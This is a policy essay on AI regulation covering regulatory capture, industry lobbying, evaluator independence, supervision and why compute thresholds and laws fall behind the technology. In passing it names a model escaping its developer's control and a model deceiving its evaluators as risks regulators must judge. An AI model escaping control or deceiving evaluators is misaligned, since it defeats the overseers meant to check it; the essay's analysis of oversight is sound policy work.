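The Civil Aeronautics Board, which Congress later abolished, is the closest to a proven case of regulatory capture. It decided which airlines could fly where and what they could charge. Between 1950 and 1974 it received 79 applications to start scheduled domestic airlines and granted none. At Senate hearings in 1975, a Justice Department official complained that regulatory agencies generally used their discretion to favour the companies they were supposed to regulate.

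McDonnell's *What caused airline deregulation* summarises Martha Derthick and Paul Quirk's explanation. Members of Congress used public hearings to expose the Civil Aeronautics Board's protectionism, economists supplied the analysis, and the economist Alfred Kahn became the board's head and pushed for reform. Most large airlines objected, with United the main exception, but Congress ended the controls on routes and fares in 1978. Two years later it loosened trucking regulation despite opposition from trucking companies and their drivers' union.

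Stigler's theory did not predict deregulation. *The Economic Theory of Regulation after a Decade of Deregulation* (Peltzman 1989) tries to reconcile the two by suggesting that an industry may stop defending regulation once rising costs have used up the profits that regulation created. That explanation fits some industries but fits trucking poorly, because trucking companies still had a lot to lose from deregulation.

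Other famous examples of capture look less convincing. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to open more frequencies to broadcasters, and many writers have attributed this to the influence of existing stations. Moss and Carpenter report that listeners and manufacturers also supported the decision because they wanted cheap radios and clear reception. Mine inspectors became more aggressive after widely publicised disasters, as Peltzman's model would suggest.

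Moss and Carpenter therefore distinguish weak from strong capture. If a regulation has benefits B and costs K, and industry influence reduces its value by C, the public gains

B − K − C.

Suppose an AI licence prevents $10 billion of harm a year and costs $4 billion. If industry influence reduces the benefit by $3 billion, the public is still $3 billion a year better off than with no licence. This is weak capture, and the sensible response is to repair the licence. If influence reduces the benefit by more than $6 billion, the capture is strong, and it is better to abolish or replace the system. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare.

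They also think that firms now try to weaken regulation more often than they try to use it against competitors. These two kinds of capture need different remedies. Exempting small developers from a licence makes it much less likely to become a barrier to entry, but doesn't stop large developers from getting easy tests.

### The AI industry's influence

Kevin Wei and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*. The experts worried mainly that the industry would get weak rules or none, or would steer regulation towards some goals at the expense of others. Fifteen described influence over which issues reach the agenda, 13 mentioned lobbying and other advocacy, and 10 mentioned influence over academic research. Control of information came up in nine interviews, cultural capture through the companies' status in seven, and influence over the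 media also in seven. The study is useful for identifying possible methods of influence, but interviews cannot show how often any of them has changed a policy.

Thomas Metcalf's *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025) argues that regulation meant to make AI safe is at particular risk of capture. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, illustrates the risk with economist Bruce Yandle's story of bootleggers and Baptists. Baptists support a ban on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers quietly support it because it removes their legal competition. In AI, sincere safety advocates make strict rules respectable, and incumbents profit from them. The institute notes that quality-adjusted prices for generative AI have fallen about 80 percent since 2023, which gives incumbents a reason to want protection.

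The theory of regulatory capture is plausible but very hard to test. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that Representative Sam Liccardo sees support for disclosure and outside audits from both the large developers and the safety advocates. This shared support could be a sign of capture, or audits could be a good idea that the companies can accept.

The AI industry is politically active but divided over regulation. OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed about $3 million in lobbying spending for 2025, and Meta disclosed about $26 million. In August 2025, investors and executives, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million that opposes candidates who favour strict state regulation of AI. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to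 Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want stronger safeguards.

Competition between industry groups makes it harder for any one of them to get the policies it wants. It may not help the public much, though, because both sides are spending money from the AI industry, and people without a stake in an AI company have no comparable funding.

### When companies ask for regulation

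*Of course the government should regulate AI*, a 2026 Los Angeles Times column, accuses AI companies of wanting only the regulation they designed. Its main example is the White House accord of September, which includes no government oversight. Gary Marcus summarised the message as "Trust us." The column is also suspicious of OpenAI's proposal to make CAISI the main federal regulator, because nearly every AI company belongs to a consortium run by CAISI's parent agency.

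A company can gain as much from choosing its regulator as from changing the rules. The column draws a parallel with the cryptocurrency industry. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, then head of the exchange FTX, asked Congress to put cryptocurrencies under the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which was short of money and overworked, while the Securities and Exchange Commission was well funded and sceptical.

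Some critics would rely on existing law. Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, argues that product liability and other long-standing laws already cover AI companies. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, adds that organised companies shape technology-specific statutes more easily than general rules that judges have developed over centuries. The case for relying on existing law is good for ordinary harms, but not for a catastrophe whose damages no developer could pay.

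Amodei replies to the critics that the usual delay between a technology's first harms and effective rules could be fatal with AI. That may be both true and convenient for Anthropic. It seems better to look at what a proposal would require its sponsor to do than to guess at motives, and one of Anthropic's proposals is specific enough to examine this way.

In October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic's representatives had been showing lawmakers a draft bill. According to the Reuters account in CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the bill would require developers to test their models, publish the findings and submit to independent evaluators. The government could block a model only if there were a foreseeable and imminent danger of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people dead or badly hurt. The danger would have to come from a biological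 weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control.

Under Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill, only the Commerce Department could seek to block a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) adds that the framework behind the bill covers only developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion.

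The draft would do little to keep out startups, so it doesn't fit Stigler's theory well. Its limits on government power are more suspicious, because Anthropic lost nearly three weeks of sales from its best models after the June export directive and the bill would prevent a repeat. But a judge's involvement would also protect every other developer from arbitrary orders, and American courts might insist on it anyway. The requirement that a danger be imminent is harder to defend, because a regulator would often need to act before it could prove imminence. Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other frontier developers had done, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

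### A referee that the industry pays

On 14 July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body that would examine frontier models before release and could slow the industry if necessary (Constantin 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*). He based the proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that brokers fund and the SEC oversees.

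TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* describes a proposed body that AI developers would fund. Independent technical experts would hold most of the seats on its board, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers. At first, developers would voluntarily share models up to 30 days before release. Later, a model would have to pass tests before anyone could deploy it in the American market. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the plan. Amodei preferred a federal agency like the FAA, with legal power to block unsafe models.

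Startups' and universities' models would be exempt unless they reached the frontier. The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says "nobody in the world knows what happens next"* treats this exemption as an answer to the charge of regulatory capture, but it addresses only the concern that large companies want to hold back small ones. Large companies might also want lenient tests, which the exemption would not prevent.

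FINRA's funding is more secure than the AI body's would be under this plan. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so it can risk offending almost any one of them. If five developers funded the AI body equally, each would provide a fifth of its budget, and any of them could leave after a harsh report during the voluntary period. Compulsory fees fixed in law would remove most of that threat. The developers could still press jointly for a small budget, so Congress or an independent commission should set the total.

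### What happens when the subject of a test pays for it

Under Anthropic's draft, developers could pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the outcome. The FRONTIER Act also relies on private assessors. According to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, it includes conflict-of-interest rules and has the Government Accountability Office check each year whether the market for assessors is open and independent. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported that an earlier draft would have made large developers hire licensed auditors every six months.

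An evaluator paid a fixed fee, whatever it finds, still has a reason to go easy on a developer that can choose someone else next time. Suppose the evaluator earns a profit of $5 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the contract for another six years. A harsh report that loses the client would cost it $30 million. The evaluator would also struggle to replace the business, because there are only a handful of frontier developers.

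Credit-rating agencies provide a natural experiment. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies whose bonds it rated, while Standard & Poor's charged investors until 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's until it also began charging issuers. Its ratings then rose to match Moody's, mainly for bonds with large fees or poor credit.

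An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested a remedy. Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, describes the experiment, which they ran with the state regulator on 473 plants. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the regulator assigned the auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other inspectors repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year the auditors' pay depended on their accuracy.

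Auditors in the new system were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and the plants cut their pollution. This is by far the best evidence that a remedy for captured evaluators can work, though the experiment changed several things at once and can't show how much each contributed. The remeasurement may have been essential. A second inspector can measure the same chimney, but two competent teams might disagree in good faith about whether an AI model could help build a weapon.

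An AI regulator could still copy most of the system. It could keep a list of qualified evaluators, assign them at random, pay them from compulsory fees and have a second team repeat some of the tests. Random assignment would need limits, because few organisations can test for biological dangers and some evaluators will have worked for the developer before.

### Closing the other routes

Assigning and paying evaluators differently deals with only some of the ways in which an industry gains influence.

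| Remedy | What it makes harder | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator assigns evaluators | Shopping for a lenient evaluator | Choosing evaluators who all share the industry's outlook |
| Developers pay into a common pool | Punishing an evaluator by ending its contract | Joint pressure to keep the pool small |
| Examiners rotate between developers | Loyalty to one company | Mistakes by newcomers who don't know its systems |
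| Officials wait before joining a developer | Jobs as a reward for leniency | Rewards through consultancies or speaking fees |
| The regulator publishes its reasons | Quiet favours | Hiding behind trade secrets or security |
| Public money pays for opposing experts | Decisions based only on the developer's evidence | Withholding access to the model |
| A permanent team supervises each developer | Tidying up before an inspection | Friendship between the team and the company |

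A long ban on officials joining the industry after they leave government could do more harm than good. If an engineer could earn $1 million a year at a developer but only $250,000 elsewhere, a two-year ban would cost them $1.5 million, and many good candidates would never take the government job. Barring officials only from the companies whose models they judged would prevent the most obvious rewards for favorable decisions while deterring fewer candidates.

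Publishing the reasons for a regulator's decisions helps guard against capture because it lets outsiders object. Moss and Carpenter cite a study of the early twentieth century, which found that members of Congress were more likely to depart from their usual voting patterns after investigative journalists had written about an issue. Courts can also strike down a decision that has no reasonable basis, but someone with the right to sue has to notice it first. An AI regulator could publish a summary of each decision and let a court or a panel with security clearances see the secret parts.

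Funded opponents have a more mixed record. Daniel Schwarcz found that consumer representatives work best when they agree on their aims and have both expertise and public legitimacy. Electricity rate cases already include public advocates, who can hire accountants to challenge a company's figures. An equivalent advocate in AI regulation would need a salary, computing power, and access to the unreleased model.

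American banking offers some evidence on how much the choice of examiner matters. Federal and state agencies take turns examining many state-chartered banks on a fixed schedule. *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), by Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi, found that federal examiners downgraded the same banks about twice as often as state examiners did. Banks failed more often where this gap was larger, which suggests that a bank examined only by its state would have looked safer than it was. The study found no sign that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for private jobs. Their leniency seemed to come more from concern for the local economy and a lack of resources.

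Banking also provides the best example of continuous supervision. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had teams of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest bank holding companies. They read internal reports, questioned staff and could demand almost any document. In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025), Peter Wills argues for similar supervision of AI. Continuous supervision suits AI because serious risks can arise between releases, as they did in the Hugging Face breach.

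Closer supervision seems to make banks safer. The largest banks in each Federal Reserve district get extra attention from supervisors. In *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser (2020) compared these banks with others of similar size that ranked lower in their own districts. The closely supervised banks had less risky loans and more stable earnings, and they grew and earned about as much as the others.

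The drawback of assigning supervisors to a single company is a greater risk of cultural capture, because they have wide discretion, work largely in secret and see the same people every day. Wills proposes moving them to a different company at least every five years and having them examine the same problem across several companies at once. For AI, five years is probably too long, since staff could see a series of models approved before they moved. If supervisors instead rotated every two years, with half the team changing each year, there would always be someone who knew the company's systems.

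Expense should not be an obstacle. A team of 20 for each of ten developers would require 200 people. At $400,000 each, including overheads, they would cost $80 million a year, less than the $100 million a year that the draft preceding the FRONTIER Act would have authorised for its regulator. Recruiting 200 people who could recognise a misleading test result would be much harder, and a team without that skill would depend on the developer no matter how often its members moved.

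## Why rules fall behind the technology

Even skilled, independent examiners can find themselves enforcing a rule written for models that nobody trains any more. Rules fall behind for several reasons, and a remedy for one may not address the others.

The first delay is in passing a law. California's SB 1047 was the first American bill to focus on extreme risks from frontier models, according to Carnegie Endowment's *The State of State AI Law* (2025). Its sponsor introduced it in February 2024, Governor Newsom vetoed it that September, and a narrower successor, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The governor signed it that December and a rewritten version in March 2026, and the law takes effect in January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The British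 government elected in 2024 promised to regulate frontier development, but had not yet done so when Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman reviewed its record in *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025).

An agency then has to write the detailed rules. In the United States it normally publishes a proposal, answers the public's comments and defends the result in court. The Government Accountability Office found in 2012 that 58 workplace safety standards had taken from 15 months to 19 years to issue. The agency or a court can later undo the rules. The Federal Communications Commission required internet providers to treat all traffic equally in 2015, repealed the requirement in 2017 and restored it in 2024. An appeals court struck it down in January 2025.

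| Process | Time taken |
|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act, from passage to taking effect | about 18 months |
| California, from the introduction of SB 1047 to SB 53 taking effect | 23 months |
| EU AI Act, from proposal to entry into force | 40 months |
| American workplace safety standards, average for 1981–2010 | more than 7 years |

Staff shortages slow each step, because the engineers who could design a better test are often busy running the current one. New York will fund its new AI office by charging large developers, but the office still has to find engineers.

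Companies also invest in complying with the existing rule. A developer that had spent $300 million on a laboratory for one required test would probably oppose a better test that made the laboratory useless, even if it would have accepted either test at the start. Auditors who make their living from the old test have a similar reason to defend it.

Officials may also resist change. If an official replaces a familiar test and the new one misses a dangerous model, people will ask why the official changed it. Had the old test missed the same model, the official could have said that they followed the established procedure.

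### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma that would remain even if governments worked much faster. While a technology is new, a government can change its course cheaply but doesn't know what harm the technology will do. By the time the harm is clear, people and businesses depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

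*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing California's SB 53, describes a similar "evidence dilemma." Acting too soon can entrench rules that don't work, while waiting can leave people exposed to serious harm. The law is meant to provide evidence earlier by requiring developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents.

Disclosure can help a government learn that a model is dangerous, but it doesn't solve the other half of the dilemma, because customers may already depend on the model by then. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct, which for AI favours models that the developer can still switch off after release.

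### Nuclear power and the light-water reactor

The US government wrote detailed nuclear regulations around one version of the technology, the light-water reactor, which is cooled by ordinary water. The US Navy chose this design for its submarines in the 1950s, and the first large American civilian plant, which opened at Shippingport in 1957, also used it. Robin Cowan argued in *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990) that this early lead let light-water reactors dominate the market, because companies kept improving the design they already knew, whether or not it was the best one.

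The government wrote its nuclear safety rules around the reactors that dominated the market. In 1971 it published general design criteria for water-cooled plants. A 1974 rule set a limit of 2,200 °F for the metal tubes around the fuel after a loss of cooling water. That limit is sensible for a light-water reactor, but some molten-salt reactors dissolve their fuel in the coolant and have no such tubes. A company proposing one had to explain which rules didn't apply, ask for exemptions, and persuade the regulator to accept alternatives.

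Charles Komanoff calculated in *Power Plant Cost Escalation* (1981) that the cost per kilowatt of newly completed American nuclear plants rose 142 percent after inflation between 1971 and 1978. He attributed the increase mainly to stricter safety requirements. Regulators often changed those requirements during construction, so builders had to redo finished work.

Later research attributes less of the rise in nuclear construction costs to regulation. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) breaks down the costs of American plants over five decades. More than half of the increase from 1976 to 1987 came from "soft" costs such as supervising workers. The cost of the containment building, which keeps radioactive material inside after an accident, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that. Regulation also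 contributes to soft costs, because a late change in the rules creates more work for supervisors.

The newest American reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, also suggest that licensing is only part of the problem. The application took almost four years, from 2008 to 2012, but construction took another 12, and the cost grew from about $14 billion to about $35 billion. Construction had begun before the detailed design was complete, and the company that designed the reactors went bankrupt in 2017. The regulator contributed to these problems with a 2009 rule on aircraft crashes that required design changes.

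Congress has tried to speed up nuclear regulation. In January 2019 it told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to write rules that would suit any type of reactor. The rules, known as Part 53, took about seven years and were ready in 2026. They let an applicant show that its design's risk of harm is low enough, instead of starting from criteria meant for water-cooled plants. The ADVANCE Act of July 2024 cut the fees for reviewing advanced reactors, made it easier for the commission to hire staff and set a 25-month limit for some applications that reuse an approved design.

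Reviews have become faster, though not because of Part 53. In December 2025 the commission's staff finished their safety review of a sodium-cooled reactor planned by TerraPower in Wyoming, under the rules that preceded Part 53. The review took about 18 months instead of the planned 27. Deadlines and management attention seem to have helped. Part 53 is too recent to have produced a working plant, so its effect on construction costs is unknown.

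An outdated nuclear rule blocks unfamiliar designs because a company can't build anything without permission. Most AI laws instead apply only to models above a certain threshold, so an unfamiliar kind of model may not be covered at all.

### How a compute threshold ages

Suppose that a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, and a law covers every model above that amount. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, as historical estimates roughly suggest, the computation needed for the same ability after t years is

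C(t) = 10²⁶ / 3ᵗ.

After two years, training the model takes about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, one-ninth of the law's threshold, so the law no longer covers it. If the original training run cost $100 million, the new one costs about $11 million even if chips get no cheaper. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* uses a slower estimate, in which efficiency doubles every 16 months. At that rate, the model would need 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations after two years, still well below the threshold.

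A fixed line also covers more and more developers. If the largest training runs grow fourfold a year and a smaller developer keeps pace with runs one-sixteenth the size, it will cross any given line two years after the leader. Lawmakers who want to spare such companies may raise the line, but then the law misses more:

| Years | Operations needed for the ability | Line that rises fourfold a year | Line as a multiple of the need |
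|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 1 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 4.0 × 10²⁶ | 12 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.6 × 10²⁷ | 144 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 6.4 × 10²⁷ | 1,728 |

A threshold that rises over time identifies the companies at the frontier, where new dangers are most likely to appear first. It cannot also catch a known danger as that danger becomes cheaper to produce. That requires a falling threshold, which would eventually cover a great many small developers.

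Developers can also make a model more capable after its main training, for example by giving it tools or letting it work longer on each question. *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) found that many such techniques improved test results more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have. With a fivefold gain, the dangerous ability would need about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations after two years, one forty-fifth of the original threshold.

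This has already happened, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a model trained to reason before it answers, along with a much smaller version called o1-mini. The smaller model beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, but almost certainly used fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

Counting the later training towards the total doesn't help much. At the time, observers thought it made up 10 to 20 percent of a model's training computation. Including it might raise a total from 8 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶, a small change compared with the gain in ability. The law also has to specify whether to count the computation another model used to produce the training data, or the computation from a failed run that was restarted halfway through.

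A law could instead apply to any model with a dangerous ability, whatever its size. But Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that developers would then have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, because finding one would bring them under the law.

### What lawmakers did with the line

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. No model had used that many at the time. Most American proposals since then have kept that threshold.

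| Text | What it covers | Who can change the line |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | 10²⁶ operations | Commerce Department |
| California SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing costs | A state agency, every year |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10²⁵ operations for the heaviest duties | European Commission |
| California SB 53, 2025 | 10²⁶ operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Legislature, with yearly advice |
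| New York RAISE Act, final version | The same as California | Legislature, with yearly advice from 2028 |

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it, so its threshold had little time to become outdated. If efficiency improves threefold each year, a result that took 10²⁶ operations when Biden signed the order would take only about 3.3 × 10²⁴ in December 2026.

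An early text of New York's bill, on the State Senate's website, addressed this problem by also covering models made by distillation, which means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one. The version passed in June 2025 covered these models when they cost more than $5 million in computing, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The amended law, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has no such clause. It adopted California's definitions, which made compliance simpler but removed the part of the law best suited to small, capable models.

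California's technology department must recommend updates to the definitions in the state's frontier AI law by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, but it can't make the changes itself. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains this requirement as a guard against the law gradually covering more developers than intended. The text reproduced in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* also requires the department to prefer definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that let a developer know before training whether the law will apply. Computation and revenue largely meet these conditions, while a model's abilities meet none of them. The department will therefore probably recommend changing the numbers in the existing thresholds rather than adopting a different kind of threshold.

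Congress has considered an even slower procedure. A 2025 bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal would let the energy secretary propose a new definition, but Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the definition would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution. Passing a joint resolution is about as hard as passing a new law.

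The EU's arrangement is the most flexible of these. The Commission can change the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold unless the European Parliament or member governments object, and it can apply the heavier duties to particular models below the threshold.

### Laws that start late

A law can fall behind before it applies. The EU's AI Act was supposed to impose duties from 2 August 2026 on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets credit. On 24 July the EU published an amendment that took effect three days later and moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. High-risk AI built into products such as medical devices and machinery now has until August 2028, a year later than planned.

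The duties were postponed mainly because the technical standards weren't ready. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that lawmakers wanted companies to have standards and guidelines before the duties applied. Without them, a company knows that it must manage risks but not which tests or records will satisfy an inspector. The postponement was reasonable, but it also rewarded companies that had put off preparing, and more companies may wait when the next deadline approaches.

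The EU postponed only some of its AI rules. The Commission could still begin enforcing the duties on general-purpose models in August 2026, as Tech Jacks Solutions reported when negotiators reached a deal in May. A ban on AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

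If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act draft in July 2027, most of its measures would not take effect until January 2029 because of its 18-month delay. Its sponsor, Sara Jacobs, calls the bill "built to adapt as the technology changes" in a statement from her office, but Hashim and colleagues consider the delay the bill's biggest problem.

Eighteen months is a long time in AI but very short for a government that has to hire evaluators and write safety standards, given how long workplace standards have taken. Some duties don't need a standard, though, so developers could start reporting incidents and giving evaluators access within 90 days while the regulator worked on the rest.

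### Principles first, details later

One way to keep a law current is to leave out the details that age fastest. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting with broad principles, such as a duty to make frontier systems safe and secure, while regulators and outside experts closely monitor how developers apply them. As people learn what works, the regulator would replace some principles with specific rules. A law might first require a developer to protect its model against theft, and only later specify who may enter the data centre and how they must identify themselves.

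The approach adapts quickly because a new method of attack doesn't require a new law. Ritchie and colleagues want a regulator of this kind for Britain. But it gives developers less certainty and is expensive to enforce, since someone has to judge each case. Schuett and colleagues assume that regulators lack the expertise to write detailed rules but can still judge whether a company's practices are good enough. That may be true of an obvious failure, such as a developer that never tests for hacking ability, but is less convincing for subtler questions, such as whether a model deceived its evaluators.

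Before the 2008 financial crisis, Britain's Financial Services Authority relied heavily on broad principles and firms' own judgement. In 2009 its chief executive, Hector Sants, concluded that this approach "does not work with individuals who have no principles". Close supervision might have prevented some of the trouble, so the plan for AI depends on urgently building up the regulator's staff. If the government passes the principles without hiring the staff, developers will largely decide for themselves what the principles mean.

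### Letting an agency update the law

Congress can also write specific rules and let an agency change them, as it has done in drug law. Chemists used to alter a banned drug slightly to make a legal one, and the government needed years to ban each new version. In 1984 Congress allowed the attorney general to ban a new drug temporarily after 30 days' notice. The ban now lasts up to two years, with a possible third, while officials complete the ordinary process. An AI regulator could similarly extend the law temporarily to a new kind of small but dangerous model.

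The main objection to giving an agency rulemaking power is that the agency can abuse it. thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes LawAI's Charlie Bullock as saying that the FRONTIER Act gives the regulator very strong rulemaking powers, while Anthropic's draft gives it almost none. Bullock thinks limiting these powers could make sense for someone who distrusts the executive branch, since a president could use them against a company out of favour. The government's abrupt export order against Anthropic in June makes that worry realistic.

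Congress could reduce the danger by limiting what the agency may change. The July FRONTIER Act does this by letting the regulator raise its thresholds but not lower them, which is the wrong direction for a dangerous ability that gets cheaper every year. A temporary power to lower them, with published reasons and quick court review, would fit the problem better.

### Expiry dates

A law that expires forces legislators to look at it again. The fees that pay for FDA drug reviews expire unless Congress renews them, and Congress has used each renewal to revise the agency's goals. The June 2026 draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have blocked state laws on AI development for only three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

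Legislators may let a useful law lapse if it has an expiry date. In July 2023 Congress failed to renew the programme that protected chemical plants against terrorism, and the government lost its power to inspect them. Industries that dislike a law can also demand concessions in return for its renewal. Putting the expiry date on a detail of the law, such as a compute threshold, is safer. If the threshold expired every two years and a stricter one replaced it automatically, developers would have a reason to help Congress agree on a better number. The regulator's basic powers would continue in the meantime.

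### Duties on the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid most arguments about models by regulating companies. Their sample law applies to any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research. It covers all the developer's models, including small ones like o1-mini, and its internal practices, including how it protects algorithmic secrets and checks employees. The developer would report regularly on new abilities and dangers, so nobody would need to decide when an update becomes a new model.

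Financial regulation already applies partly to the bank as a whole rather than to each product, because products change quickly and a failure anywhere in the bank can make a safe product risky. An AI developer might try to avoid this kind of regulation by splitting its spending among several companies, but courts and bank regulators have long experience with such tricks, and there are few frontier developers to watch.

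Thresholds set in dollars also become outdated. In 2010 Congress required closer supervision of banks with more than $50 billion in assets, and in 2018 it raised the general threshold to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion in assets when it collapsed in 2023, and the Federal Reserve's own review concluded that the looser approach had weakened supervision. Serious mistakes by the bank's managers and supervisors also contributed to the collapse.

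The bigger gap is that this approach misses small developers. The developer of the $11 million model in the threshold example could spend far less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that their approach may not be enough if dangerous abilities spread widely, and they have no good answer for systems behind the frontier. They suggest spending heavily on protecting critical infrastructure. Regulating companies is a good way to find new dangers early, but it won't stop them from spreading later.

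Combining the two kinds of threshold can also leave gaps. The June draft exempted any developer with less than $50 million in revenue, even a well-funded laboratory with no products to sell. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the July bill, welcomes the removal of that exemption. The investor David Sacks has the opposite complaint about a draft from Anthropic. He objects that its threshold of 10²⁵ operations will eventually cover much smaller startups, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Most startups would still be exempt if the bill keeps the revenue and spending tests in Anthropic's earlier framework, which Baker Botts describes.

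### Competing private regulators

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark propose that private companies keep the rules up to date. Governments would decide what results they want, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators to achieve them. Every AI developer would have to hire one of these regulators. A regulator that found a cheaper or more reliable test could win customers, so it would have a reason to keep up with the technology. The government would check the results and withdraw the licences of regulators that failed.

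England and Wales have a similar system for lawyers, in which a public board oversees several regulators and some firms can choose among them. The danger is that firms may choose a lenient regulator. In 2007 the American mortgage lender Countrywide switched federal regulators, moving to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had a reputation for being more lenient. Countrywide nearly failed the next year, and Congress later abolished the office.

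Suppose a private AI regulator's licence is worth $150 million in future profits, and easier tests would attract customers worth $20 million a year. Leniency is profitable unless it raises the yearly chance of losing the licence by at least 13 percentage points. For common harms, the government could compare accident rates and catch a lenient regulator fairly quickly. For catastrophes, there may be no accidents to compare until it is too late. The market for private regulators would probably work best for ordinary faults, where the case for licensing is weakest.

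*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary system in which the government authorises several private bodies to certify that developers meet a high standard of care. Certified developers are protected from lawsuits over harm that their users cause. Ball, who now works at OpenAI, argues that a single government regulator would adapt too slowly, and that several approaches should compete because nobody yet knows which is best. The plan includes safeguards against certifiers competing by offering lenient standards. A partial precedent is a 2002 law that limits the liability of companies selling approved anti-terrorism technology.

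The incentive to join depends on how much a developer expects to lose in court. If certification costs $30 million a year, a developer that expects to lose $50 million in lawsuits over misuse will join. A developer will not join if it expects to lose only $5 million because victims can rarely trace the harm to its model. But harm that victims can't trace is one of the best reasons for regulating in advance. The plan also weakens the incentives of developers that do join, since in Shavell's model liability pushes the most dangerous firms to do more than the standard requires. It could still be a good addition to compulsory rules, especially if certification had to be renewed often.

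### When slow rules are useful

Some rules should be hard to change because developers invest in meeting them. Suppose a developer builds a secure data centre that would meet the current standard for ten years. If there is a 20 percent chance each year that a new standard will make it useless, the developer can expect to use it for only about four and a half years. This more than doubles the building's cost per expected year of use, and some developers will put off building it.

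The public also benefits from stability. A president can quickly revoke an executive order, as happened to the 2023 order on AI, while repealing a statute takes a majority in both houses of Congress. Slow procedures make it harder for a company to get a safety rule relaxed just before it wants to release a dangerous model. They also protect a company from an official who wants to punish it.

A legislature can get much of the benefit of both stable and up-to-date rules by separating the provisions that need to last from those that need to change. The regulator's right to inspect, its funding, the penalties and a developer's right to appeal can stay the same for decades. Compute thresholds and lists of tests will probably need revision every year. The law could set a fixed date for these revisions, so that developers know when the rules may change, even if they don't know how.
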